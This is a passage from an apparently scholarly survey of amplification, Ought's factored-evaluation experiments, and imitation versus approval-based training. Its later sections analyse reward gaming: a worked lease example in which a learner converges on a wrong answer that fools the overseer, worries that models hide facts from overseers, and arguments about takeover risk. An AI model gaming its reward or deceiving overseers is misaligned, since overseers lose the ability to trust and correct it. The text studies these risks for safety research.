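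Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples of decomposition than these puzzles did. They still think learning to split questions will often take much less training than learning to answer them, because an expert who can answer a question unaided doesn't need to split it.

### How small errors build up

On the permutation puzzle, the learner was always less accurate than the combined system it was copying. The combined system was slightly less accurate on each harder group of questions than the learner was on the next easier group, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

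Suppose the learner miscopies 1% of the answers in every group, and its errors are independent. It then gets 99% of the two- and three-move questions right. A question with four to seven moves depends on two of those answers and one more copying step, so the learner gets about 97% of them right. On questions with 32 to 63 moves, its accuracy falls to 73%. The method therefore needs a learner that can get very close to its target on the easier questions before the harder ones depend on them.

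These puzzles were well suited to close imitation. Each question has one short correct answer, and the hand-coded expert never splits a question badly. In the comparison runs, the network learned the puzzles from the correct answers, so it was large enough for the task.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show what happens when a learner is too small to copy its teacher. Nobody ran a version with an undersized network or trained a second learner on the expert's grades for comparison.

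Christiano and colleagues point out that the mix of training questions determines how a model with limited capacity allocates that capacity, so a designer who asks more often about short routes should get better answers about short routes. The mix has to include the subquestions as well as the questions anyone cares about. It can make some questions more important than others, but it doesn't specify which wrong answer to a given question is preferable.

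The paper lists using supervised learning instead of a learned reward among the experiment's simplifications. Another was the hand-coded expert, so the results are not evidence that people can split up interesting real tasks.

### Repeating the scheme with language models

Some later developers have used the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" more loosely. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained by a method of that name, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the range to 671 billion a few months later. The company's amplification step uses techniques such as reasoning at length, checking answers and sampling several of them, and no expert has to split up the question. The company reports better benchmark scores than many rival models, but those models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how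 much the method contributed.

In a closer parallel, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) taught a language model with 582 million parameters to add in two ways. It could give the sum directly, or add the last digits and reduce the problem to one with one fewer digit. A program supplied correct examples of both methods for numbers of up to six digits. The model then used the step-by-step method to make its own training examples for longer numbers, and learned to give those sums directly.

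With no one to correct the model, a few wrong sums can lead it to produce more, a problem that Zhang and Parkes call "error avalanching". To limit this, they had the model guess the total after each of five successive simplifications and used the majority answer. They also discarded any problem for which a + b and b + a gave different results. The training loop broke down at 29 digits, after 22 rounds. The final model could add 29-digit numbers directly with at least 98% accuracy and 30-digit numbers with 88%, but it failed at 35 digits and above.

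Such gains may not come from the decomposition. A model might do as well by answering slightly harder questions directly and training on its own answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, with a small network that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. They made the numbers one digit longer each round, and the network reached 100 digits with near-perfect accuracy, without any decomposition or filtering. But on multiplication and mazes, errors accumulated and the method failed until they filtered the answers by length or by majority vote. Christiano and colleagues had compared amplification only with training on correct answers, so we can't tell from their results how much the decomposition contributed.

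Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the strongest later test of the scheme. They cite the 2018 paper as a precedent and keep its central loop, in which a model answers subquestions, a rule combines the answers, and the model trains to give the combined answer directly. They supply the decompositions ready-made, so they need no predictor. For comparison, a second model trains on its own one-step answers to the same questions.

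In one experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters wrote Bash pipelines, chains of text-processing commands. It first learned 119 single commands, such as `head -5` for "output the first 5 lines". It then trained for three rounds on pipelines of two, three and four commands, made by joining its own single commands. It improved substantially, even on pipelines of five and six commands, while the model that trained on its one-step answers made little progress. Accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands reached 88% if all the commands had appeared in the training pipelines, but only 46% if the model had practised every command singly but never in combination.

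Shin and colleagues found a similar advantage on questions such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", which the model answers by first naming King George III and then giving the year of his death. Training on such answers improved models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The smallest model gained least, but it did improve, although only 45% of its assembled answers were correct in the first round, compared with 65% of the largest model's.

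Assembled answers don't have to be perfect to be useful. Let ε be the fraction of questions with at least one wrong subanswer, and ξ the fraction for which the combining rule would go wrong even with correct subanswers. The error rate of the assembled answers, ρ, then satisfies

$$\rho \le \varepsilon + \xi .$$

The assembled answers are better training data if ε + ξ is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers in one go. For the permutation puzzle, ξ is zero because the halving rule is exact. But ξ is positive if you add long numbers by splitting them into blocks and writing the block sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 33 and 105, which are written as 33105 instead of the correct 3405.

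ε had a large effect in a route-finding puzzle, where small networks learned to cross a chain of rooms by joining routes through single rooms. A network that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

Shin and colleagues also prove that training on assembled answers improves a model if those answers are accurate enough, the sample is large enough, and training finds a good enough fit. But the proof assumes that the model can represent the correct function, so it doesn't cover a model that lacks the capacity to copy its target.

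They also tried copying as preparation for reinforcement learning. A small network that had learned to apply one or two operations to a string of letters now had to apply five. The reward depended on whether the final output was right, which a program could check. With reinforcement learning alone, the network never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. After briefly copying assembled answers, of which only 77% were correct, it improved steadily. On Python programs built from three functions, reinforcement learning made progress unaided, and copying first mainly reduced the budget needed. The model that had first copied assembled programs reached 55.6% accuracy with half the budget that the other needed to reach 54.3%.

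## Ought's experiments: from dividing the task to dividing its evaluation

The expert in the 2018 amplification experiments was a program that could always split a puzzle. Ought studied whether people could do the same with questions in ordinary English. By mid-2018, it had tried this only informally, with one person working through all the pieces of a question. Later that year, it began dividing each question among several people, none of whom saw the whole problem.

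### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Over two months, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant saw one small question at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or pass parts of it on to others as subquestions.

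A person working alone takes 5 to 10 minutes to answer one of these SAT questions. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought also decided that the time limit made the work needlessly frantic and that limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would be better. To keep the trees of subquestions manageable, it introduced "oracles", participants who had all the background information and unlimited time. The oracles answered the subquestions that people could clearly break down further, so that everyone else could work on those where this was less clear.

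In a second set of experiments, participants took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming problems from Project Euler and left notes for whoever came next. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. This is only weak evidence against decomposition, because some participants could not have solved the problems alone, strangers sometimes introduced bugs into each other's programs, and 15 of the problems got fewer than five turns. Ought regarded all these experiments as exploratory, and its tentative view was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

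### Why Ought changed direction

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to divide a task and began asking them to divide the evaluation of someone else's answer. It gave four reasons for the change.

If experts can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of small steps. Ought wanted to use such experts as they are, including machine learning systems trained as a single unit, as long as people could evaluate their answers. The argument for this approach has become more persuasive as language models have improved, but it still depends on evaluation, because an expert's ability to give a good answer doesn't help people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

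Ought also thought that judging is often easier than doing, since checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving one. But a completed Sudoku contains everything the checker needs, while an expert's claim that a music review never mentions the drummer does not. To check that claim, somebody has to read the whole review, just as the expert had to.

Ought also changed its design because of the size of the trees. It had found that dividing any interesting task takes an enormous number of small steps. It could have oracles handle most of the branches and an adversary choose which ones to expand, with the adversary winning if decomposition failed somewhere. But that experiment would already be close to factored evaluation, in which one expert tries to get a bad answer past the judges. This explains how Ought arrived at the new design, but it is a weak argument for it, because the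 trees in factored evaluation also turned out to be very large.

The last reason was that an inexact imitator can't learn from a demonstration alone which of its imperfect copies are better, whereas a judgement of its own work can serve as its reward. In Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk, the two competing answers stand for two samples from a language model, and the judge's choice between them provides the model's reward. The talk equates this with iterated amplification with reinforcement learning as the distillation step.

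This argument doesn't show that judges can provide the reward accurately. They would also have to rank two flawed answers, because a weak learner will often produce nothing better. Suppose a reviewer finds an album disappointing but admires the band, and the learner produces two answers, "The reviewer dislikes the band" and "The reviewer loves the album". Both are wrong, and a useful reward would have to reflect which is worse. Ought's experiments always used either an honest answer paired with a malicious one or claims that were clearly true or clearly false, so they didn't test whether judges can rank flawed answers.

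Ought thought deployed systems would probably use both generation and evaluation, or some other mechanism that combined their advantages.

### The reading game

The new experiments took the form of a game, usually about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to decide what the reviewer thinks of the album but can read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who can read the whole review each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to make the judge accept a plausible falsehood. The experts may say anything, except that they can't lie about the review's exact words or where a quotation appears in it.

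The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answer each question, again one honestly and one maliciously, and a different judge chooses between their answers by the same rules. That judge may also ask questions, which go to further judges, so the game can end only if some judges choose without asking any.

Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer finds the album uneven, while the malicious expert says the reviewer considers it the band's best. The judge asks for the harshest sentence in the review. The honest expert quotes "The second half is padding", and the malicious expert quotes a mild complaint about the cover. A second judge can easily tell which sentence is harsher without seeing the rest of the review. The first judge can then use that choice to reject the malicious expert's answer. But if the malicious expert gets a judge to accept even one wrong answer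 to an important subquestion, the answer to the original question may be wrong too.

By October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. In one game, which Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. After more than two months, the first judge hadn't chosen an answer.

To make games finish, Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to dispute only one path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. If the tree has four levels of subquestions and every judge above the bottom level asks three, this cuts the number of subquestions from 120 to 4. But when so few judgements decide the game, a careless mistake does more damage. Ought had already seen skilled participants misread a question or the text, so it planned to give each piece of work to several people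 and let them vote.

Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win. But many of their tactics depended on the game's particular rules or on features of Pitchfork reviews. Ought decided that its own staff should develop strategies and test them on small trees first. One candidate, from William Saunders, was to have the experts write out a complete argument in advance and then check it piece by piece.

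### Arguments about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published a study of this kind. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotations from the review.

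Each argument had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with several subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A judge saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the claim or subclaim was true given that evidence.

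At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold, and the whole claim counted as true only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the original 51 claims.

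The results at depth 2 depended on how Ought combined the estimates. Ought reports precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept) and accuracy (the share of all claims that the judges classify correctly). The number of accepted false claims can be calculated from these three figures.

| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims accepted |
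|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1 of 25 |
| the 1st percentile is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1 of 25 |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 8 of 25 |
| the 50th percentile is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 4 of 25 |

(Ought's discussion of individual errors counts nine accepted false claims for the 25th percentile, not eight.)

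The first row looks fairly good, but Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The last two rows are only slightly more accurate than calling every claim false, which would give an accuracy of 0.51. The first percentile is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, so under the best setting, a single judge who rated any step well below 23% could cause the whole claim to be rejected.

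Such a strict rule helped because the judges were credulous and disagreed widely. For most steps, the judges' average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. But the weakest-link rule also makes true claims less likely to be accepted. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they accept a true claim with four steps only 66% of the time.

It isn't clear that dividing the argument helped. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so each judge sees all of it. With settings that Ought fitted separately, depth 1 gave a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. The study doesn't show whether depth 2 was significantly better. At depth 2, judges weighing a main claim against its subclaims could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.

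Ought lists other limitations. Its own employees wrote both the claims and the supporting arguments, and they chose claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and left out the judgements of those who said it had influenced them.

### The evidence that wasn't there

To see why judges made mistakes, Ought examined the errors under the 25th-percentile rule. The judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

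One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These could all be true even though the claim was false, because the reviewer was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

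A judge could find support for almost every part of the claim and still miss the gap, just as a judge can confirm every noun on a list without noticing that one is missing. The second expert couldn't point out the gap either, because the reviewer never wrote that their excitement was not about the politics.

Even when a review contradicts a claim, the contradiction may not fit into a short quotation. To support the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, the expert quoted phrases that called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as the rest of the review made clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But this evidence was scattered through the review. Reviews could be up to 5,000 characters long, while rebuttals were limited to 200.

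Indirect evidence also contributed to six of the judges' twelve rejections of true claims. In one review, a paragraph about a series of small humiliations a woman suffers conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence in it does. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims with their own evidence, but had not tested this. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a related experiment in which judges saw arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer. The debates did not help them. The set-up was different, but the result makes it harder to assume that better opportunities to argue would be enough.

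### What these grades would teach a learner

Nobody trained a learner on Ought's grades. Ought used human participants because it thought machine learning was not yet advanced enough to answer complex questions in ordinary language. Training on human grades would also have required many judgements. The depth-2 arguments took about 32 each, so 10,000 rewards would have required more than 300,000. Still, the error rates give a rough estimate of what a learner would be rewarded for.

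Suppose a learner reads a review, writes a claim, and builds an argument for it. Its reward is 1 if the judges accept the claim and 0 otherwise. Let a be the fraction of its claims that are true, t the probability that the judges accept a true claim, and f the probability that they accept a false one. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = t\,a + f\,(1-a) = f + (t-f)\,a.$$

We also have to assume that t and f are the same for the learner's claims as for the experts', and that they don't change during training.

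With the strict rule in the first row of the table, t is 10/24, or about 0.42, and f is 1/25, or 0.04. A learner whose claims are true half the time earns an average reward of 0.23. If it improves to 90% true claims, it earns 0.38. With the 25th-percentile rule, t is 0.50 and f is 0.32, so the same improvement raises the average reward only from 0.41 to 0.48. The second rule gives higher rewards but about half as much incentive to be truthful.

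The difference also shows in a single comparison. Suppose the learner writes one true claim and one false one, and the judges' errors on them are independent. Under the strict rule, the judges accept only the true claim 40% of the time and only the false claim 2% of the time. In the other 58% of cases, both claims get the same reward, so the learner gains nothing from the comparison. Under the 25th-percentile rule, the judges favour the true claim 34% of the time and the false one 16%.

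Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study how such errors affect reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They predict that the learner will improve as long as t is greater than f, and that errors will slow this improvement without changing where it ends. If t equals f, the reward gives no direction, and if t is smaller than f, the learner gets worse. They found the same turning point when they added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python code. For Ought's experiments, t − f is 0.38 with the strict rule and 0.18 with the 25th-percentile rule, so this analysis suggests that a learner could improve with either.

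But averages can hide important differences. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for all the answers to a problem together, the model stayed within about one percentage point of its score without errors, up to an error rate of 20%, though their uncertainty allows for larger losses. At an error rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864 when they reversed the result for each answer separately, 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, and 0.900 without errors, although they repeated some of these runs only twice.

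Plesner and colleagues caution that random errors do not model persistent blind spots, which Ought's judges seem to have had. Suppose the judges accept 60% of the false claims whose only fault is missing evidence. Such a claim then receives a higher average reward than a true one, which receives 0.42, and training would make these claims more common even if the judges caught nearly all other falsehoods. The error rates we assumed to be constant would then rise as the learner improved its reward.

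The reward would also affect which true claims the learner makes. The learner could get more reward for reporting that a reviewer praises the photography, if a short quotation proves it, than for explaining that the film is avant-garde, if that takes two paragraphs to establish. So it might become more truthful while avoiding the claims that most need an expert.

### Matching a person's steps exactly

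While people were playing the reading game, Ought also tried to automate some of their work with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. For this, Ought returned to imitation and trained the model on human demonstrations of how to split a question.

One system broke up questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?", searched Google for the subanswers and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions in its collection correctly. For a second project, Ought compiled questions that call for a numerical estimate, such as how many cells an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog has. The demonstrated solution was to find the volumes of the frog and of one of its cells, then divide the first by the second. Ought had to write its examples in a rigid format before GPT-2 could learn from them, and even then the model's predictions matched the human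 steps only 15% of the time on questions held back from training.

Ought called the results of both projects weak initial evidence that this kind of training might be promising. It's hard to say how weak, because an exact match with the demonstration is a poor measure of a good decomposition. Dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a typical cell would work just as well as using volumes, and so would multiplying the frog's mass by the number of cells per gram. But because neither matches the demonstration, both count as failures, just as much as dividing the frog's length by the volume of a cell, which is nonsense.

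Suppose people use six sound methods for a question equally often, and the demonstrator used one of them. A model that picks one of the six at random will match the demonstrator about 17% of the time. A score of 15% might therefore come from a model that is usually right or from one that is usually wrong, and someone has to read the 85% of predictions that didn't match to find out which.

The same difficulty arises in mathematics but is easier to solve there. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the recorded answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that such rule-based checkers mark many valid answers as wrong, so the learner misses rewards it should have received. It proposes having a small language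 model review the answers that the checker rejects.

A better checker can recognize that two expressions have the same value. But the frog's volume and its mass are different quantities, so even a perfect test of equivalence would reject one of the two methods. A judge would have to check whether the proposed subquestions can be answered and whether their answers would settle the original question, which doesn't require comparing the decomposition with a demonstration.

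Ought never published the larger experiments on factored evaluation that it had hoped to run next. When Evans (2020) announced the film-review study in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there would be any more. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which presents its forecasting tool Elicit, describes factored cognition and factored evaluation as "yet unproven".

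By 2022, Ought was arguing for supervising each step of the work and had become less willing to use systems trained as a single unit. It counted splitting a question as one of the steps, so people could give feedback on the split. For example, a person could approve a plan to weigh the frog instead of measuring its volume, even if no demonstrator had thought of that plan.

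## Training on an overseer's approval, and the risk that it is exploited

A learner rewarded by judges like Ought's might learn to exploit their mistakes. In 2019, as Ought and Christiano moved from copying towards grading, other researchers asked whether this risk was a reason to stay with copying.

### The two updates

William Saunders compared the two kinds of training in a forum post published as William_S. In his notation, M1 is the current learner and M2 is the overseer, a more capable system made of several copies of M1. Given a question Y, the learner assigns a probability p(X) to every possible answer X. The overseer can either answer Y itself or answer the question "How good is answer X to Y?" by giving a score, which we write as r(X).

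Imitation needs a target answer, X\*. In the version that Rohin Shah described in a comment on the post, X\* is the overseer's own answer to Y. Supervised learning then moves the learner's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log p(X^*),$$

which makes the overseer's answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the learner draws an answer X from its own distribution, the overseer scores it, and the parameters move in the direction

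$$r(X)\,\nabla \log p(X).$$

This second rule is called REINFORCE, and it can be derived from the learner's average score, which is the sum of p(X) r(X) over all answers. If the overseer stays fixed during the update, a small change in the parameters affects only the probabilities, so the gradient of the average score is the sum of r(X) ∇p(X). Because ∇p(X) equals p(X) ∇log p(X), that sum is the average of r(X) ∇log p(X) over the learner's own samples. The training program therefore needs only the overseer's scores, however the overseer arrives at them.

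Shah wondered why reinforcement learning was needed here. Its usual difficulty is working out which of many actions led to a later reward, but the overseer grades one complete answer. Christiano replied that a language model writes its answer one word at a time, so each word is an action and only the finished answer earns a reward. He added that the rule also needs a baseline. In the simplest case, the program subtracts the learner's average score from each reward, which makes below-average answers less likely.

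### Four answers about a lease

Suppose the question is "How much notice must the tenant give to end this lease early?" The overseer scores answers from 0 to 1. It gives extra credit for citing a clause but doesn't check what the clause says, so an answer can earn that credit by citing clause 14, which is about rubbish bins.

| | Answer | What it is worth | Overseer's score | Learner's starting probability |
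|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Two months, or three if the notice ends in December." | 0.90 | 0.90 | practically 0 |
| B | "Two months." | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | "One week." | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| D | "One week, under clause 14." | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The overseer wrote answer A, which combines two clauses that are many pages apart. The learner cannot produce A because it has to answer in a single pass. Training it to imitate A therefore does not teach it to prefer B to C, and it may keep answering "One week" most of the time.

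With reinforcement learning, the learner's average score starts at about 0.29. C scores below this average and becomes rarer, while B scores above it and becomes more common. D scores highest, but the learner produces it only once in a hundred attempts, so at first it makes little difference. Up to this point, the reward has worked as Ought hoped it would for an imperfect learner.

Once the learner gives B almost every time, however, its average score is about 0.70, so B is no better than average and only D still scores above it. Each time the learner happens to produce D, training makes D more likely, and with enough training the learner will give D almost every time. The more rarely the learner produces D at first, the longer this takes.

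### Copying an overseer that searches

Saunders's own imitation update differed from Shah's. It starts with the learner's answer, samples many others, has the overseer score each one, and keeps the best as X\*. The learner is then trained to produce X\*. Saunders wrote the gradient of p(X\*) rather than of its logarithm, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. He claimed that with a perfect distillation algorithm and unlimited computation, this update and REINFORCE would both converge on the answer the overseer scores highest, which is D in the lease example.

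Wei Dai asked why an imitator should look for the highest-scoring answer. An overseer might consider only a few possible answers, perhaps for safety, and an imitator should then reproduce whatever the overseer chooses from those few. Shah agreed that neither scheme sounded like imitation. He said the supposed imitation update was a way of doing reinforcement learning by random search, since the algorithm would still work if you replaced the overseer's score with any other reward.

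In the lease example, the overseer's own answer is A, so a perfect imitator in Shah's sense says A, even though D would score higher. The two methods give the same answer only if the overseer answers by searching everything it could say for the highest-scoring answer.

William_S replied that he did mean a human who is allowed to do anything to find an answer, including running such a search. People could tell the human to search less, but he thought this might be hard without making the system less capable. Somebody would also have to work out what a "safe limited search" looks like.

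### Whose search is safer?

Dai and Christiano discussed the risk at more length in another forum thread that year. Dai worried that the overseer's evaluation might have a security hole. Given enough computation, reinforcement learning would eventually find an answer that exploited the hole and make that answer more likely. The overseer would have to be free of such holes, which seemed much harder than what imitation requires of it. Experiments at the time had shown little of this behaviour, but Dai suspected that researchers were not using enough computation to produce it.

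Christiano's main reply was that the holes need fixing anyway. A good way to solve many problems is to search through many actions for the one that an evaluator rates highest. He thought an AI system would have to be able to do this after training too, or it could not compete with systems that could. Iterated amplification also does a lot of optimization without reinforcement learning, because it multiplies individual people's optimization. For instance, if 10,000 assistants each compare ten answers, they consider 100,000 between them, and a flaw that affects one answer in 50,000 will probably turn up.

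Dai still thought the overseer's search would be safer. An overseer knows what the particular question is about, so it can decide how many answers to consider and how to avoid producing one that might trigger a flaw. For the lease, it might consider only answers based on clauses that mention notice, and then it would never propose D. Reinforcement learning's search is "dumb" by comparison, and a designer has to choose its safeguards in advance for every situation.

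Christiano's reply shows that imitation doesn't remove the problem when a task requires a wide search, but not that the two methods are equally exposed to it. An overseer that compares ten answers to each question will rarely encounter the one-in-50,000 flaw, while a training run that samples millions of answers will encounter it many times and reinforce it each time.

### Keeping the learner near an imitator

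One of the remedies Christiano suggested was to stop the learner from moving too far from an attempted imitation of the overseer. (Another was his "meeting halfway" procedure, in which the demonstrator adapts to the learner.) A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the reward. If q is the imitating model's distribution over answers, the learner looks for the distribution p that maximizes

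$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}\,[\,r(X)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution has p(X) proportional to q(X) e<sup>r(X)/β</sup>. With the starting probabilities in the lease example as q, this gives the following results.

| β | B | C | D | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, imitation only | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
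| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 9% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.4% | 29% | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 0.91 | 0.20 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score rises in every row, but the answers improve only up to a point and then become much worse. Of the values in the table, β = 0.2 gives the best answers, but someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop there.

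In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that the strength of a KL penalty is hard to choose if the overseer can't tell when the learner is exploiting the reward. They add that distance from the starting model isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. In the lease example, the penalty holds D back only because the imitating model rarely says D. If that model had started with D at 30% and B at 1%, the penalty would have protected D, the bad answer.

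Quantilization, which both Dai and Christiano mentioned, limits the search in another way. The learner ranks the imitator's answers by score and picks at random from some top fraction of them, instead of seeking the highest score. In our example, the top 10% consists of D's one percentage point and nine of B's thirty, so the learner says B 90% of the time and D 10%, for an average worth of 0.64. No answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was under imitation, so a flaw that the imitator almost never triggers stays rare. But the top 1% contains only D, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the fraction and the distribution to draw from are difficult to choose.

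### Making the overseer harder to fool

Christiano hoped to solve the problem mostly with what he calls security amplification, which takes a system that some inputs can fool and combines copies of it into a larger system that is harder to fool. Each copy might see only a small piece of the input. For the lease, one copy could receive clause 14 and the question "Does this clause set a notice period?" It would say no, and D would lose its high score.

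Dai worried that people can make mistakes when splitting up a task, just as they can when programming. If nobody thinks to ask whether a second clause changes the notice period, the overseer might give B full marks. Christiano had acknowledged a related limit, which is that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training can introduce new ones, and a learner may be unable to represent any secure way of behaving.

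William_S also hoped that the overseer could work harder on each new answer as the search goes on. If one answer in a thousand would fool the overseer and its effort never changes, about a thousand of the first million answers will fool it. But if extra effort cuts the nth answer's chance of fooling it to 0.001/n², the expected number that do stays below 0.002 however long the search continues. This works only if enough effort will expose any bad answer and that much effort is feasible. He also suggested an overseer that rejects many good answers to avoid accepting bad ones, much like the strict rule in Ought's film-review experiment. He described both ideas only as promises still to be fulfilled.

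In a later discussion, he proposed limiting what the learner can say. An automatic check could discard any answer that isn't in a library of approved sentences or a direct quotation from the text. A sceptical human judge could also quickly reject anything they don't understand. A direct quotation from clause 14 would mislead very few people, but the automatic check would also discard answer A, because it doesn't appear in any sentence of the lease.

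### Recursive reward modelling and the case for imitation

Another research programme relied on rewards from the start. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, divides the problem of making an agent do what its user wants into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training the agent on that reward. In the recursive version, agents trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent. For example, a user who wants an agent to give legal advice might first train one agent to find relevant clauses and another to spot conflicts between them, then use both to grade the advice.

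Leike and colleagues thought that a better reward model could in principle prevent reward gaming. They wrote that whether this would work in practice was arguably one of the biggest open questions about their approach and possibly its greatest weakness. They found some encouragement in successful experiments with learned rewards in simple games and simulated movement. They also noted that an agent in a complex environment can't give its reward model arbitrary inputs, because the agent has to bring about the situation that would fool the model. This limit helps less when the task is to answer questions, because the learner writes the text that the overseer grades.

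Hubinger is more optimistic about imitation because he thinks we know more about what it would produce. With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitative amplification approaches a huge tree of humans who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH. People can at least reason about what such a group would do and give its members careful instructions. The corresponding tree for approval-based amplification also has models between the humans, and each model acts to maximize the approval of the people and models below it. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that this tree is safe, especially if the models learn to game the approval.

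Hubinger thinks approval-based training could have some advantages over imitation. Models trained this way might find ideas that no human would have had, and they might become more helpful to the overseer. But they might also learn to hide facts from the overseer or produce ideas that merely sound good. If those ideas take a long time to fail, approval-based training will look better than it is. He would therefore try imitation first, even though it might turn out to be less capable.

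*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes the stronger claim that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans probably would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator is likely to imitate humans well.

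Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an accurate predictor of human behaviour needs some part that decides what to think about. Because this part's goal is accurate prediction, it might try to seize the world's resources to predict better. They reply that the part's decisions have never had any visible effect outside the predictor's own computation. The simplest account of what those decisions do therefore includes only effects on that computation, so the part has no reason to believe that it can influence the outside world.

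Their argument concerns extinction, not ordinary mistakes like C. It also depends on good imitation. A learner that can't match its target may do something its teacher would never choose, as Christiano's block-stacking robot illustrates. An amplified overseer may also behave in unfamiliar ways, since no human has worked with thousands of copies of an AI system.

William_S was most optimistic about using both imitation and REINFORCE. He thought imitation might produce fewer surprises, because it uses only processes that people have demonstrated, and that REINFORCE could converge faster if the human data is poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

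Imitation and approval could also train different parts of one system. In his example, a system plays an Atari game and learns to choose actions that get a high evaluation. It learns to evaluate an action by imitating an overseer who asks what would be most useful to know about the action's consequences. It learns to answer that question from a reward for usefulness. Better answers improve the evaluation, which improves the choice of actions. He later said he would use imitation as much as possible and approval only where necessary, but he worried that many problems would require approval.

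### Approving one step at a time

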